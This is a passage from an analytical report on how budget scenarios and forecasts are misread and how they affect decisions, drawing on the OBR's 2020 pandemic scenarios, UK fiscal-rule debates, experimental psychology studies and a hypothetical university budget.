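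State stress tests have not had a good trial. The only national recession since Utah's first test came in 2020, lasted two months and was followed by large federal aid. California's governor had proposed $20.5 billion in reserves for that year (Petek, 2020, *Taking Stock of California's Recession Readiness*), and the state soon had record surpluses. A state with small reserves might have come through the pandemic almost as well. California's general reserves are still about $20 billion, though its budget has grown considerably.

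## How scenarios and assumptions are misread

Readers can judge what an office's figures mean when it publishes its assumptions, but they may still misunderstand the figures. Most people learn about a projection from a headline, a speech or a colleague, and the figure usually reaches more people than the assumptions do.

Readers can misread a forecast when they overlook its conditions or range, or don't know how likely a scenario is. Suppose the invented university publishes a forecast surplus of $2 million, which depends on the legislature approving the $60 million state grant. A newspaper that reports "University to make $2 million surplus" has turned a conditional projection into a prediction. A trustee may hear that the result will probably be between a $5 million deficit and a $7 million surplus, but remember only the $2 million. If staff hear about the recession scenario, with its $16.24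 million deficit, and conclude that job cuts are coming, they have treated a severe case as the expected one.

### The OBR's coronavirus scenario

On 14 April 2020, three weeks into the UK's first national lockdown, the OBR published a scenario for the economy and the public finances. It assumed three months of full lockdown, then three months in which the government gradually lifted the restrictions. OBR (2020) estimated the output each industry would lose during the full lockdown, such as 90 per cent in education, 85 per cent in hotels and restaurants, and 5 per cent in finance. Health care was an exception, with output rising by half. Weighted by the size of each industry, the loss was 35 per cent of GDP in the second quarter. The OBR assumed that the loss would halve in the third quarter and disappear in the fourth. The fall for the year is roughly the average of the four quarters:

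(0 + 35 + 17.5 + 0) ÷ 4 ≈ 13 per cent

The OBR warned that the scenario was not a central forecast, and that the risks around it were not evenly balanced, because it had no basis for knowing how long the lockdown would last. It called the scenario a "reference" because it would use it to judge new data and estimate the cost of the government's response. It also let readers adjust the main assumption, the length of the lockdown. Each extra month of full lockdown would take about another 3 per cent off the year's GDP, so a six-month lockdown would mean a fall of about 22 per cent.

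Some journalists, and a Treasury minister, kept the distinction between a scenario and a forecast. Horti (2020), in *UK GDP could shrink by 35 per cent in second quarter*, quoted the OBR's description of "one scenario of many that could unfold". Reuters' *UK economy could shrink by the most in 300 years in 2020* (2020) reported that the OBR was not making an official projection. Six weeks later, the minister, Agnew (2020), began an account of the figures in a written answer to Parliament, *National Income*, with "In this scenario GDP is assumed to".

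Other reports presented the scenario as a prediction. The Press and Journal's *Coronavirus outbreak will hit economy harder than First and Second World Wars* (2020) opened with the statement that the economy "is forecast to shrink by a record 35%" and mentioned the three-month assumption only in its third sentence. Fox (2020), in *UK Faces 35% Economic Slump From COVID-19 Lockdown*, wrote that the UK was "expected to suffer" the fall, citing OBR "forecasts".

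The BBC changed its wording during the day. The first headline on its *Coronavirus* story was "UK growth could drop by record 35% by June". Half an hour later it was "UK economy should shrink by record 35% by June", which corrected a confusion between growth and output but replaced "could" with "should". Editors later restored "could". The final version, BBC's *Chancellor Sunak warns of 'tough times' for UK economy* (2020), called the scenario "a forecast" in its opening sentence, then reported the Chancellor's warning that "the forecast was only one possible scenario", which could leave readers unsure whether it was a forecast or a scenario.

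Specialists also confused scenarios with forecasts. In *UK on course for deepest recession in three centuries* (2020), the Resolution Foundation, an economic research organisation, said the pandemic was "on course" to cause the biggest annual fall in GDP since the 1700s, and referred to "these forecasts". It also warned that this was only one scenario, and that a longer lockdown or lasting economic damage could make the outcome worse. According to The Week's *Reaction*, several commentators thought the OBR was not pessimistic enough. That criticism was misplaced if it treated the scenario as a forecast, but the OBR's choice of assumptions was open to criticism, since it had assumed a fairly short lockdown and no lasting damage.

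These are only a handful of reports, and nobody can know how journalists would have covered the scenario without the warnings. The careful reports suggest that the warnings had some effect, but the OBR's own summary made them easy to miss. The second of its key results was "Real GDP falls 35 per cent in the second quarter", without the lockdown assumption, which was in a separate bullet point above. The OBR also listed its figure in a table beside estimates from banks and consultancies, and it published only one full scenario, which people who need a number will use.

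GDP actually fell by about a fifth in the second quarter. Someone who had read the 35 per cent as a forecast would call that a large miss, but a reader who took it as a conditional calculation would first ask how closely the lockdown matched the assumption, and then which industries had kept working better than the OBR expected.

By July 2020 the OBR had three scenarios. Reuters' *UK economy risks shrinking 14% this year, budget forecasters warn* led with the worst, a fall of 14.3 per cent, but it also gave the central scenario's 12.4 per cent and made clear in its first sentence that the larger fall depended on lasting damage. Still, a reader who remembered 13 per cent from April and saw 14 per cent in July would have concluded that the outlook had worsened slightly. In fact, the updated version of the April scenario, which the OBR now called the "upside", showed a smaller fall than before,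 10.6 per cent.

### One number for the UK margin

In June 2026 the OBR called its fan charts, scenarios and sensitivity estimates "at least as important" as the central forecast for people who make or scrutinise budgets. Public debate has focused instead on the margin against the main target, which was £14.5 billion in October 2026. *Rachel Reeves v the OBR* (Stewart, 2025) attributed the then Chancellor's scramble for welfare cuts in March 2025 to OBR projections of a shrinking margin. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) argued in *The UK's approach to fiscal policy needs a rethink* that the OBR should stop making the margin the centrepiece of its assessment. The IFS finds that ministers adjust taxes and spending almost one for one when the central forecast moves.

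In May 2026 David Miles, one of the economists who lead the OBR, explained to the Treasury Committee's *The OBR* (2026) inquiry why it makes little sense to treat a forecast as a pass or a fail. A forecast margin of £5 billion might mean a 51 per cent chance of meeting the target, and a shortfall of £5 billion a 49 per cent chance. The difference is trivial for a government that spends about £1.5 trillion a year, yet in public the first counts as a pass and the second as a fail.

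A Chancellor who focuses on the single number isn't necessarily misreading the forecast. The OBR's legal test has only two possible results, and Miles acknowledged that this explains the media's attention to that number. If a small forecast surplus became a small deficit, even a Chancellor who understood the fan chart would have to respond. Better charts wouldn't change this, because the rule reduces the range of outcomes to one number.

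Changing the rule is difficult. The IFS would replace the margin with red, amber and green ratings for several measures of the public finances, with the Treasury defining the colours. Laura van Geest, a former head of the CPB, the Dutch government's independent forecaster, was sceptical. She told the committee that when the CPB replaced decimals with arrows in its assessments of election manifestos, parties worked out that an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 was enough to earn an upward arrow. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of CBO, suggested a target with a tolerance of perhaps 5 per cent on either side. That would help with small errors, but the lower edge of the band could become the new pass mark.

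A larger buffer is a simpler remedy, and the Lords Economic Affairs Committee recommended one in April 2026. The committee concluded that a small buffer encourages "a pre-occupation with the headroom figure itself", according to Wired-Gov's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published*. Keeping the money unspent is politically difficult. Andy King, a former member of the OBR's leadership, told the committee's *The UK's fiscal framework* (2025) inquiry that governments treat a buffer as "a war chest", and that a bigger one attracts more bids to spend it.

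Other critics think the OBR's number has too much authority. New Economics Foundation's *A quiet spring statement is good for all of us* (2026) complained that people treat a single OBR estimate as "gospel truth", which gives the office an effective veto when the margin is small. Miles partly agreed, telling MPs it would be excellent if a Chancellor more often said the OBR was too pessimistic about a policy and went ahead anyway. The Chancellor would still have to report the OBR's forecast, but voters would see two reasonable views of an uncertain future.

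### The 2025 review and the OBR's response

Van Geest had also led the third external review of the OBR, published in February 2025. According to the OBR, one of the review's main recommendations was to deepen the effect of the OBR's communications on the UK's fiscal debate. Explaining the advice on scenarios, she told the Treasury Committee that the OBR's press releases gave prominence to growth and the fiscal forecast. She said they could also, or instead, present the forecast with the uncertainty around it, scenarios that might change it, and an assessment of long-term sustainability.

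The OBR published its response in July 2025. By then, it had carried out the recommendations on its independence and was still working on the others. The next spring, it had a chance to present its forecast differently because a change in the law meant it no longer had to assess the fiscal targets twice a year. *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) describes how the OBR used the extra space in the March 2026 outlook to emphasise the range of outcomes and to stress that a forecast is "never just a single path". The OBR also added indicators similar to the IFS's traffic lights. Tom Josephs, another of its leaders, told MPs that the conflict in the Middle East, which broke out at about the same time, had somewhat overshadowed this material. The March outlook is therefore a poor test of whether a different presentation changes the debate.

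The OBR has been more reluctant about another of van Geest's suggestions, a "standstill" scenario that shows what it would cost to keep public services as they are. If the number of pupils rose while the schools budget stayed the same, for example, the scenario would show the extra money needed to keep class sizes unchanged. Ireland publishes something similar, and van Geest said nobody in the Netherlands would consider it political. The OBR's discomfort is understandable, because the law bars it from considering alternative policies. But a standstill scenario would make it easier for readers to see what the stated-policy baseline assumes about services.

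Openness can also cause misunderstandings. In *The OBR*, the Resolution Foundation's evidence to the same inquiry, Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) praised the office for publishing far more detail than the Bank of England. They also noted that publishing the dates on which it would send draft forecasts to the Treasury led people to speculate about the drafts around those dates. The OBR left several media misconceptions about its forecast uncorrected until after the November 2025 Budget, when its chair set out the facts in a letter to the Treasury Committee. Curtice and colleagues recommend publishing the forecast, excluding new measures, before the Budget. Van Geest and Elmendorf support this, and the Dutch already do it.

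### Fifty-year scenarios as doomsday forecasts

Long-term projections are especially easy to mistake for predictions because their final numbers are striking. The OBR warned in July 2026 that its fifty-year scenarios should "not be seen as forecasts", since governments would almost certainly act before debt reached the 300 per cent of GDP projected in the baseline. Elmendorf gave MPs similar advice about CBO's thirty-year projections, and Josephs repeated the point for the OBR. Yet one MP at the same hearing described the OBR's task as "defining a quite severe doomsday scenario".

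The warning is accurate, but readers can do little with it. Van Geest said that people struggle to grasp debt of 300 per cent of GDP. Dutch forecasters instead report how much the government would have to improve its budget now to give future generations the same benefits as current ones. Politicians can compare that figure with the savings from, say, a later pension age. The OBR publishes a similar figure, a permanent improvement of 3.8 per cent of GDP, but the debt figure is easier to put in a headline.

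Miles suggested that the OBR could be starker about what unsustainable debt would mean for children alive today. That might win more attention for the report, which former OBR chair Robert Chote told the Lords committee gets far less than the twice-yearly outlooks. But it could also strengthen the impression that the office is predicting disaster. Leading with the improvement needed would be safer, because that number describes a choice and is hard to mistake for a prediction.

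### What experiments show about readers

Psychologists have studied the wording of uncertainty mostly in weather, climate, health and intelligence reports. Their results suggest that where an explanation appears matters a great deal. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle and colleagues (2019) ran an online study in which 924 people read statements using the vocabulary of US intelligence agencies, where "very unlikely" means a 5 to 20 per cent chance. Some participants saw the numbers in brackets after the words, some could open a table of definitions, some could hover over the words to see the numbers, and some had no guide. People's interpretations matched the intended meaning 66 per cent of the time with the numbers in brackets, compared with 32 per cent without a guide. The table and the hover text made no substantial difference.

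The pattern extends beyond Americans and intelligence reports. Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested how people in 24 countries, using 17 languages, interpreted the probability terms of the UN's climate panel. Readers took phrases such as "very likely" to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the scientists intended, and interpreted them more accurately when a numerical range accompanied the words. A budget office that calls a deficit "unlikely" and defines the word in an annex should expect similar confusion.

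People also have trouble with conditional statements. Evans, Handley and Over (2003) described a pack of coloured cards and asked how likely it was that "if the card is yellow then it has a circle printed on it". The correct answer is the share of yellow cards that have circles. About half the participants reasoned this way, but many others gave the share of all cards that were yellow with circles. Suppose there were a 50 per cent chance of a three-month lockdown, and an 80 per cent chance that such a lockdown would cut GDP by at least 30 per cent. Readers who made the same mistake would put the chance that a lockdown would cut GDP that much at 40 per cent instead of 80. Later experiments with everyday statements about causes found much less of this error, so it may be a smaller problem in budget forecasting.

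Ranges alarm readers less than officials often fear. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Giving a number with a range made people see it as more uncertain but hardly reduced their trust in it. A vague verbal warning that the number was uncertain reduced trust more. The numbers were estimates of present facts, such as unemployment, and readers might react differently to a forecast. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) found that some people think every value in a range is equally likely, while others expect values near the middle. Adding a best estimate made more people expect values near the middle, which is a reason for a budget office to keep its central figure beside the range.

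Readers may prefer a precise estimate even when it is wrong. Yaniv and Foster (1995) told people that US federal spending on education was $22.5 billion and asked them to choose between two estimates of it, $20 billion to $40 billion and $18 billion to $20 billion. Most chose the second, although only the first contained the true figure. If journalists and ministers share this preference, they will keep asking for one number even when forecasters give them fan charts.

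The word "could" is particularly risky in describing severe scenarios. Teigen and Filkuková (2013) found that people use "can" for the most extreme outcome in a range, but that readers think the outcome is fairly probable. "The economy could shrink by 14 per cent" is true if there is any chance of it, so readers could plausibly come to expect the worst case without anybody making a false statement.

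### Which disclosure practices have evidence behind them

The best-supported practice is to put the condition in the same sentence as the number. Both experiments on verbal probabilities found that people use an explanation they can't avoid reading and largely ignore one they have to look up. This evidence is indirect, since Wintle and colleagues tested definitions of words, not budget assumptions. The OBR could have written its bullet point as "If the full lockdown lasts three months, real GDP falls 35 per cent in the second quarter". A journalist could still have removed the condition, but only deliberately.

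A randomised trial of press releases gives some support for this. Adams and colleagues (2019) edited 312 health press releases, for example so that headlines claimed no more than the research supported. When the published release had a suitable headline, 60 per cent of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 32 per cent otherwise. But press offices didn't always use the edits, and the difference between the groups as originally assigned was only 56 per cent to 52 per cent. The larger gap may therefore partly reflect which offices were willing to be careful. The cautious releases received as much coverage as the others, so a budget office would probably lose little by wording its own releases cautiously.

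The case for neutral names rests on examples. The best known is RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario in climate research that many scientists and journalists described as "business as usual". Hausfather and Peters (2020) argued in *Nature* that this had led people to treat an unlikely worst case as the expected future. A misleading name can evidently do harm, but a neutral one may not prevent it. Reporters called the OBR's "reference" scenario a forecast within hours, although the OBR had chosen the name with care.

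Stating what a scenario is for is sensible advice, but there is even less evidence for it. In a separate note on its coronavirus analysis, OBR (2020) explained that the scenario's main value was to sketch how the disruption might affect the public finances and provide a reference point for later developments. None of the coverage described above repeated that purpose. Stating the purpose may matter more inside an organisation, where a trustee who knows that a column is there to test the reserves has less reason to treat it as a forecast.

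Budget offices could test at modest cost whether readers understand a summary better when the conditions are in the same sentences as the figures. An office could show half of a survey sample its usual summary and the other half a version rewritten this way, then ask both groups what the office expects to happen.

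## Experiments on whether scenarios improve judgement

Understanding a scenario and its conditions may not help a trustee make a better decision. Advocates say that working through scenarios makes people less overconfident, meaning less likely to give ranges that are too narrow. If a university registrar gives a range for enrolment every year and is 90 per cent sure of each one, the result should fall outside the range about one year in ten. In experiments, results fall outside people's ranges far more often than that. A scenario might help by making the registrar imagine outcomes that the range left out.

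### Does reading scenarios lower confidence?

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, tested the effect of scenarios on MBA students' forecasts. The students chose their own strategic questions, such as a company's market share or profit margin, and made a forecast with a range around it. After working with scenarios, they widened their ranges. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found the opposite effect when psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades. Those who had used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group.

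Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest two reasons for the disagreement. The MBA students knew more about their questions than the undergraduates did about murder rates. Schoemaker also had no control group, so his students may have widened their ranges partly because he asked them the same question twice.

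The two experiments also measured different things, so their results may not conflict. A finance director who reads one account of a recession and another of a boom might widen her range for enrolment from 9,700–10,300 to 9,200–10,500, yet feel surer that 10,000 is the best single guess because she has spent an hour thinking about it. Psychologists have found that extra information can have both effects at once. The width of the range matters more for a budget, since it affects how much money the university keeps in reserve.

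Work on sales forecasting mostly supports Kuhn and Sniezek. Schnaars and Topol (1987) had already found that optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios raised people's confidence in their forecasts without making the forecasts more accurate, and Önkal and colleagues (2013) later found that scenarios raised confidence even when people gave ranges.

### Experts and real investments

The case for scenarios is stronger when researchers look at choices. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) report an experiment with 252 graduate management students on framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a plan that "keeps 70 of 100 posts" will usually attract more support than the same plan described as one that "cuts 30 of 100 posts". Scenario planning reduced this bias. Students also rated the quality of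 their decisions higher with scenario planning than with traditional planning tools, but this may only mean that they liked the method.

Phadnis and colleagues studied how scenarios affect people who make such decisions professionally. They ran three one-day workshops at American transport agencies that were deciding on roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The agencies invited chief executives of freight companies, transport managers and government planners, among others, and told them their views would inform the agencies' plans.

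Each expert first filled in a questionnaire that asked whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned the experts at random to one of three or four scenarios. Each group read its scenario, watched a video about it, discussed it and voted on the investments, then answered the questionnaire again. After lunch, everyone saw all the scenarios, heard how each investment had fared in them and answered the questionnaire a third time.

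Many experts changed their answers, but their overall confidence barely changed. In the first workshop, on 16 investments, experts gave 343 pairs of answers, one before and one after the full exercise. In 55 per cent of the pairs, the recommendation or the confidence behind it changed. The experts were "highly certain" of 158 answers before the exercise and 157 after. In the second workshop, at an ocean port, 69 per cent of 285 answers changed, while average confidence rose from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent.

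The direction of the changes depended on the scenario. In the port workshop, after experts had seen only their own group's scenario, 63 per cent of changed answers about investments the group had found useful became more favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changed answers. For investments the group had found wasteful, 69 per cent became less favourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. Experts who had been completely certain beforehand were about half as likely as average to change their answers.

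In the third workshop, 27 experts chose among four ways of funding 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible option committed the agency to specific projects, and the most flexible set aside a sum of money for a type of infrastructure without specifying the projects.

| Option | Before scenarios | After all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4 (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

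This is the most useful result for anyone who plans budgets, because a budget needs flexibility when a forecast fails, but the evidence for it has weaknesses. The agencies needed every expert's opinion, so the researchers could not keep a control group, and some people would have changed their answers anyway when asked again. The questionnaire also pointed out which options were more flexible. The statistical tests treated the 351 pairs of answers as independent, although they came from 27 people, which makes the results look firmer than they are. Nobody can yet know whether the flexible choices were better, because the investments have to last for decades.

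### Forecasts that got worse

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, designed a task with a right answer. The participants were 68 business students taking a forecasting course at Bilkent University in Turkey. They saw invented weekly demand figures for six phones and tablets over 20 weeks. Demand for each product varied randomly around 125 units, typically by 12.5 units for three products and 25 for the others. The students forecast the next week's demand, stated how sure they were that demand would be within 5 per cent of their forecast, and divided a production capacity of 750 units among the products.

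One group saw only past demand. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, worded mildly for one group and strongly for the other. For one phone, the optimistic scenario mentioned good reviews and the pessimistic one a dispute with a supplier.

| | Average error of forecast (units) | Expected total sales (units) |
|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 665 |
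| Mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 |
| Forecasting software | 10.7 | |

Scenarios made the forecasts about 40 per cent less accurate. People who extrapolate a graph tend to give too much weight to the last point, and the students did so even without scenarios. When the last week's demand was 10 units above average, it added about 11 units to their forecasts without scenarios and about 15 with them. Goodwin and colleagues think that students whose graph had just turned up believed the optimistic story and discounted the pessimistic one, and that those whose graph had just turned down did the reverse. If so, the two stories did not cancel out as they should have, but gave each student a reason to believe in a random movement.

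The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either. All but six of the 408 answers about confidence implied that demand varied less than it really did, and the three groups were about equally bad. Even a perfect forecast had only a 38 per cent chance of being within 5 per cent of demand for the steadier products, and a 20 per cent chance for the others. The students who had read scenarios still rated them above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting.

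The experiment was somewhat unfair to scenarios. Demand was random, so neither the reviews nor the supplier could affect it, and the best response was to ignore both stories. A real supplier dispute might well reduce sales, and a forecaster who had read about it would do better than one who had only the graph. The experiment measures how far a story can distract people when it contains no information, and forecasters often can't tell when that is the case.

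Showing people both a best and a worst case may also distort how they judge each one. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock market index, assuming that a best or worst case came true. People who had seen both cases made more extreme forecasts for each than people who had seen only one, although seeing the other case should not have affected their forecasts.

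### Why a detailed story seems likely

Two errors of reasoning explain much of the harm. The first is the conjunction fallacy, which is to judge a combination of events more likely than one of the events alone. Suppose the university's chance of a recession next year is 15 per cent, the chance that the legislature then cuts the grant is 60 per cent, and the chance that enrolment falls below 9,600 if both have happened is 40 per cent. The chance of the whole story is:

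15% × 60% × 40% = 3.6 per cent

Each condition added to a scenario makes it less likely. But it also makes the scenario easier to believe, because the recession explains the cut and the two together explain the missing students. One trustee might put the chance of enrolment falling below 9,600 at 5 per cent, while another, who has heard the full scenario, might put the chance of that scenario at 10 per cent. They can't both be right, because the scenario is only one of the ways enrolment could fall that far.

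In a 1981 experiment described on Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, 68 per cent of subjects thought President Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers and cut aid to local governments than to support unwed mothers. Cutting aid sounded like Reagan, which made supporting unwed mothers easier to accept. Professionals also make the mistake of judging two events together more likely than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) asked forecasters at a conference to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and the average estimate was 0.14 per cent. Other forecasters at the conference estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations, and gave 0.47 per cent.

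Schoemaker knew about this fallacy and thought scenarios worked because of it. People who ignore unlikely outcomes give ranges that are too narrow, and a persuasive story makes an unlikely outcome seem more likely, so one bias offsets the other, although the two need not be the same size.

The second error is the unpacking effect. When people split an event into its possible causes and judge the probability of each, the total is usually higher than the probability they gave the whole event. Suppose a trustee puts the chance of a deficit at 37 per cent and of a surplus at 63 per cent, the same as the finance office's estimate from past errors. After a scenario workshop, the trustee estimates the chance of a deficit from each main cause separately. The answers are hypothetical.

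| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recession | | 15% |
| Fewer out-of-state students | | 12% |
| Pay settlement above forecast | | 10% |
| Rise in suppliers' prices | | 11% |
| Any other main cause | | 16% |
| **Deficit, total** | **37%** | **64%** |
| **Surplus** | **63%** | **63%** |
| **Sum** | **100%** | **127%** |

Unpacking isn't always a mistake, since the trustee may have forgotten about suppliers' prices the first time. But if the figures add up to 127 per cent, at least one of them must be too high. Dividing every figure by 1.27 brings the total back to 100 per cent but leaves the chance of a deficit at 50 per cent, so the correction removes only about half of the increase. The outcome that the workshop discussed in detail still gains probability at the expense of the other.

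The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which political experts imagined many ways in which Canada might break up or the Japanese economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards, the average expert gave the possibilities for Canada a combined chance of 158 per cent, according to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary for Econlib (2006). The exercise also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. That is weaker evidence of harm than a total above 100 per cent, which is wrong whatever happens, because a forecaster can be right to give an event a 10 per cent chance and then not see it happen.

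The experts who erred most were specialists in the subject with open-minded habits of thought, whom Tetlock calls foxes. His hedgehogs, who explain events with one big theory, dismissed the unlikely scenarios, and their probabilities still added up correctly. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow found that experts with strong theories were also more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. Foxes were generally the better forecasters in Tetlock's research, so a scenario exercise may most harm the judgement of the people an office would otherwise trust.

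### Training that improved accuracy

Tetlock later helped test whether forecasters could learn to use scenarios without these errors. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes work with volunteers who forecast world events for a competition sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. In the first year, 2011–12, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and draw decision trees, and warned them about incoherent stories and probabilities that add up to more than one. Probability training taught them to start with how often similar events had happened before, and to average estimates from several sources.

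The researchers scored each forecast by adding up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5, so lower is better. These are the averages for people who worked alone:

| Training | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
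|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Across all the groups, people given scenario training forecast more accurately than people given no training, and people given probability training did better than both. This is the best evidence that scenario methods can improve accuracy, because the researchers assigned people at random and checked their forecasts against events. But the gain was small, and the course included the warnings that Tetlock's earlier experts had not received. In the second year the researchers kept the probability training and dropped the scenario course.

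Other remedies have done less well. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports that professional analysts who had just learned a structured method for weighing rival explanations were slightly less accurate and less consistent than colleagues from the same intake who had not learned it. Both groups were prone to the unpacking effect. In *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons found that asking people to divide 100% among all possible outcomes usually made them more overconfident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed.

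### From the laboratory to the budget office

In most of these experiments people produced the numbers in their heads. In a budget office a model multiplies 9,000 students by $11,640, and a vivid account of the recession doesn't change the result. A calculation by Goodwin and colleagues suggests that using a model protects decisions as well as forecasts. They took each student participant's production plan, replaced the participant's forecast with the software's, and shared out all 750 units. Expected sales rose to between 681 and 699 units in every group, and the groups no longer differed significantly. However, the participants never saw the software's forecasts and might have overruled them.

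Budget staff can also overrule a model. An analyst who has spent a week writing a recession scenario may be tempted to move the baseline towards it, much as the students favoured the story that fitted the last point on the graph. An office can reduce this risk by closing the baseline before work on the scenarios starts. If work on a scenario uncovers a real fact, such as a supplier in trouble, staff can reopen the baseline and record the reason in the assumptions register.

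The model does not correct poor inputs. Someone still has to decide how far enrolment falls in a recession, and the contrast experiments suggest that an analyst who writes the best and worst cases side by side will push them too far apart. Using the size of the changes in an actual downturn avoids this. The choice of scenario can also be influenced. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduates, in which first giving people a real but one-sided account of the business environment changed the futures they imagined and the scenarios they wrote. A finance team that prepares its scenarios in the week of a stock market crash will probably focus on crashes.

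The laboratory results apply most directly to estimating probabilities, because few offices have a model that gives the chance of a scenario. If the finance office estimates the chance of a deficit from past forecast errors before the workshop, it can compare that figure with the trustees' 64 per cent afterwards. Once an office has given a probability to a single event, such as enrolment below 9,600, it should not raise the figure as the scenario gains detail.

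*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports the experiment closest to a board's own decision, because a computer tool did the calculations. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, given several objectives and a very uncertain future. Some used a version of the tool built around scenarios and others a version built around forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that did fairly well across the whole range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

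The university would face a similar choice over the contracts that cost $1 million a year and let it cut costs by $10 million in a recession. Its balance in each case would be:

| | Baseline | Downturn |
|---|---|---|
| Standard contracts | +$2.00m | −$16.24m |
| Flexible contracts | +$1.00m | −$7.24m |

The standard contracts are the better choice on the baseline alone. Trustees who see both columns will choose the flexible contracts more often if they behave like Gong's participants or the transport experts. The flexible contracts are better only if the chance of such a downturn is above one in ten a year, and both the table and the experiments make it easy to overlook that probability.

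## How past budget scenarios compared with events

If a university forecasts a $2 million surplus and runs a deficit, the forecast was wrong. A scenario is harder to judge because it gives the balance only for a stated set of conditions. If no recession comes, the invented university can't check its projection of a $16.24 million recession deficit against events. An office can still learn from its old scenarios by asking whether the outcome fell within their range, whether the assumptions came true, and whether the model produced accurate results for the conditions that occurred.

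### Marking a conditional statement

In this hypothetical example, a recession reaches the university. The middle column of the table shows the old model's results when the finance office enters the actual student numbers, tuition and grant.

| | Downturn scenario | Same model, actual drivers | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 9,000 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Net tuition per student | $11,640 | $11,800 | $11,800 |
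| Net tuition | $104.76m | $112.10m | $112.10m |
| State grant | $57.00m | $50.00m | $50.00m |
| Other income | $20.00m | $20.00m | $18.00m |
| Costs | $198.00m | $198.00m | $198.00m |
| **Balance** | **−$16.24m** | **−$15.90m** | **−$17.90m** |

The scenario came within $1.66 million of the recorded deficit because two larger errors almost cancelled out. Enrolment fell only half as far as the office had assumed, so tuition income was $7.34 million higher than in the scenario, but the grant fell by $10 million instead of $3 million. The middle column also contains an error that better assumptions would not have fixed. Other income is still typed into the model as $20 million, so the deficit in that column is $2 million too small.

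Checking only whether the result fell within the published range would lead to a different conclusion. The university published two balances, +$2 million and −$16.24 million, and the result was just outside that range. An office could always pass this check by publishing a very wide range, so passing means little unless the range was narrow enough to be useful.

A government's forecaster also has to separate its own errors from changes in policy. CBO's *Uncertainties in Projecting Budget Surpluses* (2001) shows how CBO allows for later laws. In January 1994 CBO projected revenue of $1,630 billion for 1999. It estimated that tax laws passed since then had reduced the figure by $11 billion, so it compared the outcome with $1,619 billion. Actual revenue was higher by 2.3 per cent of GDP, so allowing for new laws made the miss slightly larger. One weakness of the method is that any mistake in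 the cost estimates, which CBO and Congress's tax staff made when the laws passed, counts as an error in the projection.

The OBR divides the unadjusted gap between forecast and outcome into policy changes, economic conditions, statistical reclassifications and a remainder, which includes faults in its models and judgements.

### The OBR's pandemic scenarios

In July 2020 the OBR published three scenarios for the five years to 2024-25 in its *Fiscal sustainability report* (2020), because the pandemic had made its March forecast out of date. They differ mainly in how quickly the economy recovers and how much lasting damage the pandemic does. Output regains its previous peak by early 2021 in the upside scenario, by the end of 2022 in the central one and only in the third quarter of 2024 in the downside one. The OBR also assumed that 10, 15 and 20 per cent respectively of furloughed workers,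 whose wages the government was subsidising, would become unemployed when the subsidy ended.

The table compares the scenarios with the outcomes in the OBR's June 2026 evaluation, except for unemployment, which comes from its January 2023 one.

| | Upside | Central | Downside | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting loss of output | None | 3% | 6% | GDP mostly between upside and central |
| Unemployment rate, 2021 | 5.6% | 10.1% | 11.6% | 4.2% (2021-22) |
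| Rise in consumer prices by 2024-25 | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 23.8% |
| Borrowing in 2020-21, % of GDP | 13 | 16.4 | 21 | Between upside and central |
| Borrowing in 2024-25, % of GDP | about 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

The scenarios did well in the first year. The central scenario put borrowing in 2020-21 at £322 billion, and the outcome was about £313 billion. The OBR's March 2020 forecast of £55 billion was £258 billion too low. The close match partly reflected offsetting errors. The OBR finished the scenarios before the Chancellor announced new measures on 8 July, which the Treasury said would cost up to £30 billion, and before the Treasury disclosed another £32.9 billion of departmental spending. Borrowing was still below the central figure, so other parts of the public finances must have done better than the OBR assumed.

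Unemployment was lower than in any of the OBR's scenarios, even though it varied between them. This was probably partly because the government extended the furlough scheme, which had been due to close in October 2020. The scenarios covered several possible effects of closing the scheme then, but not an extension.

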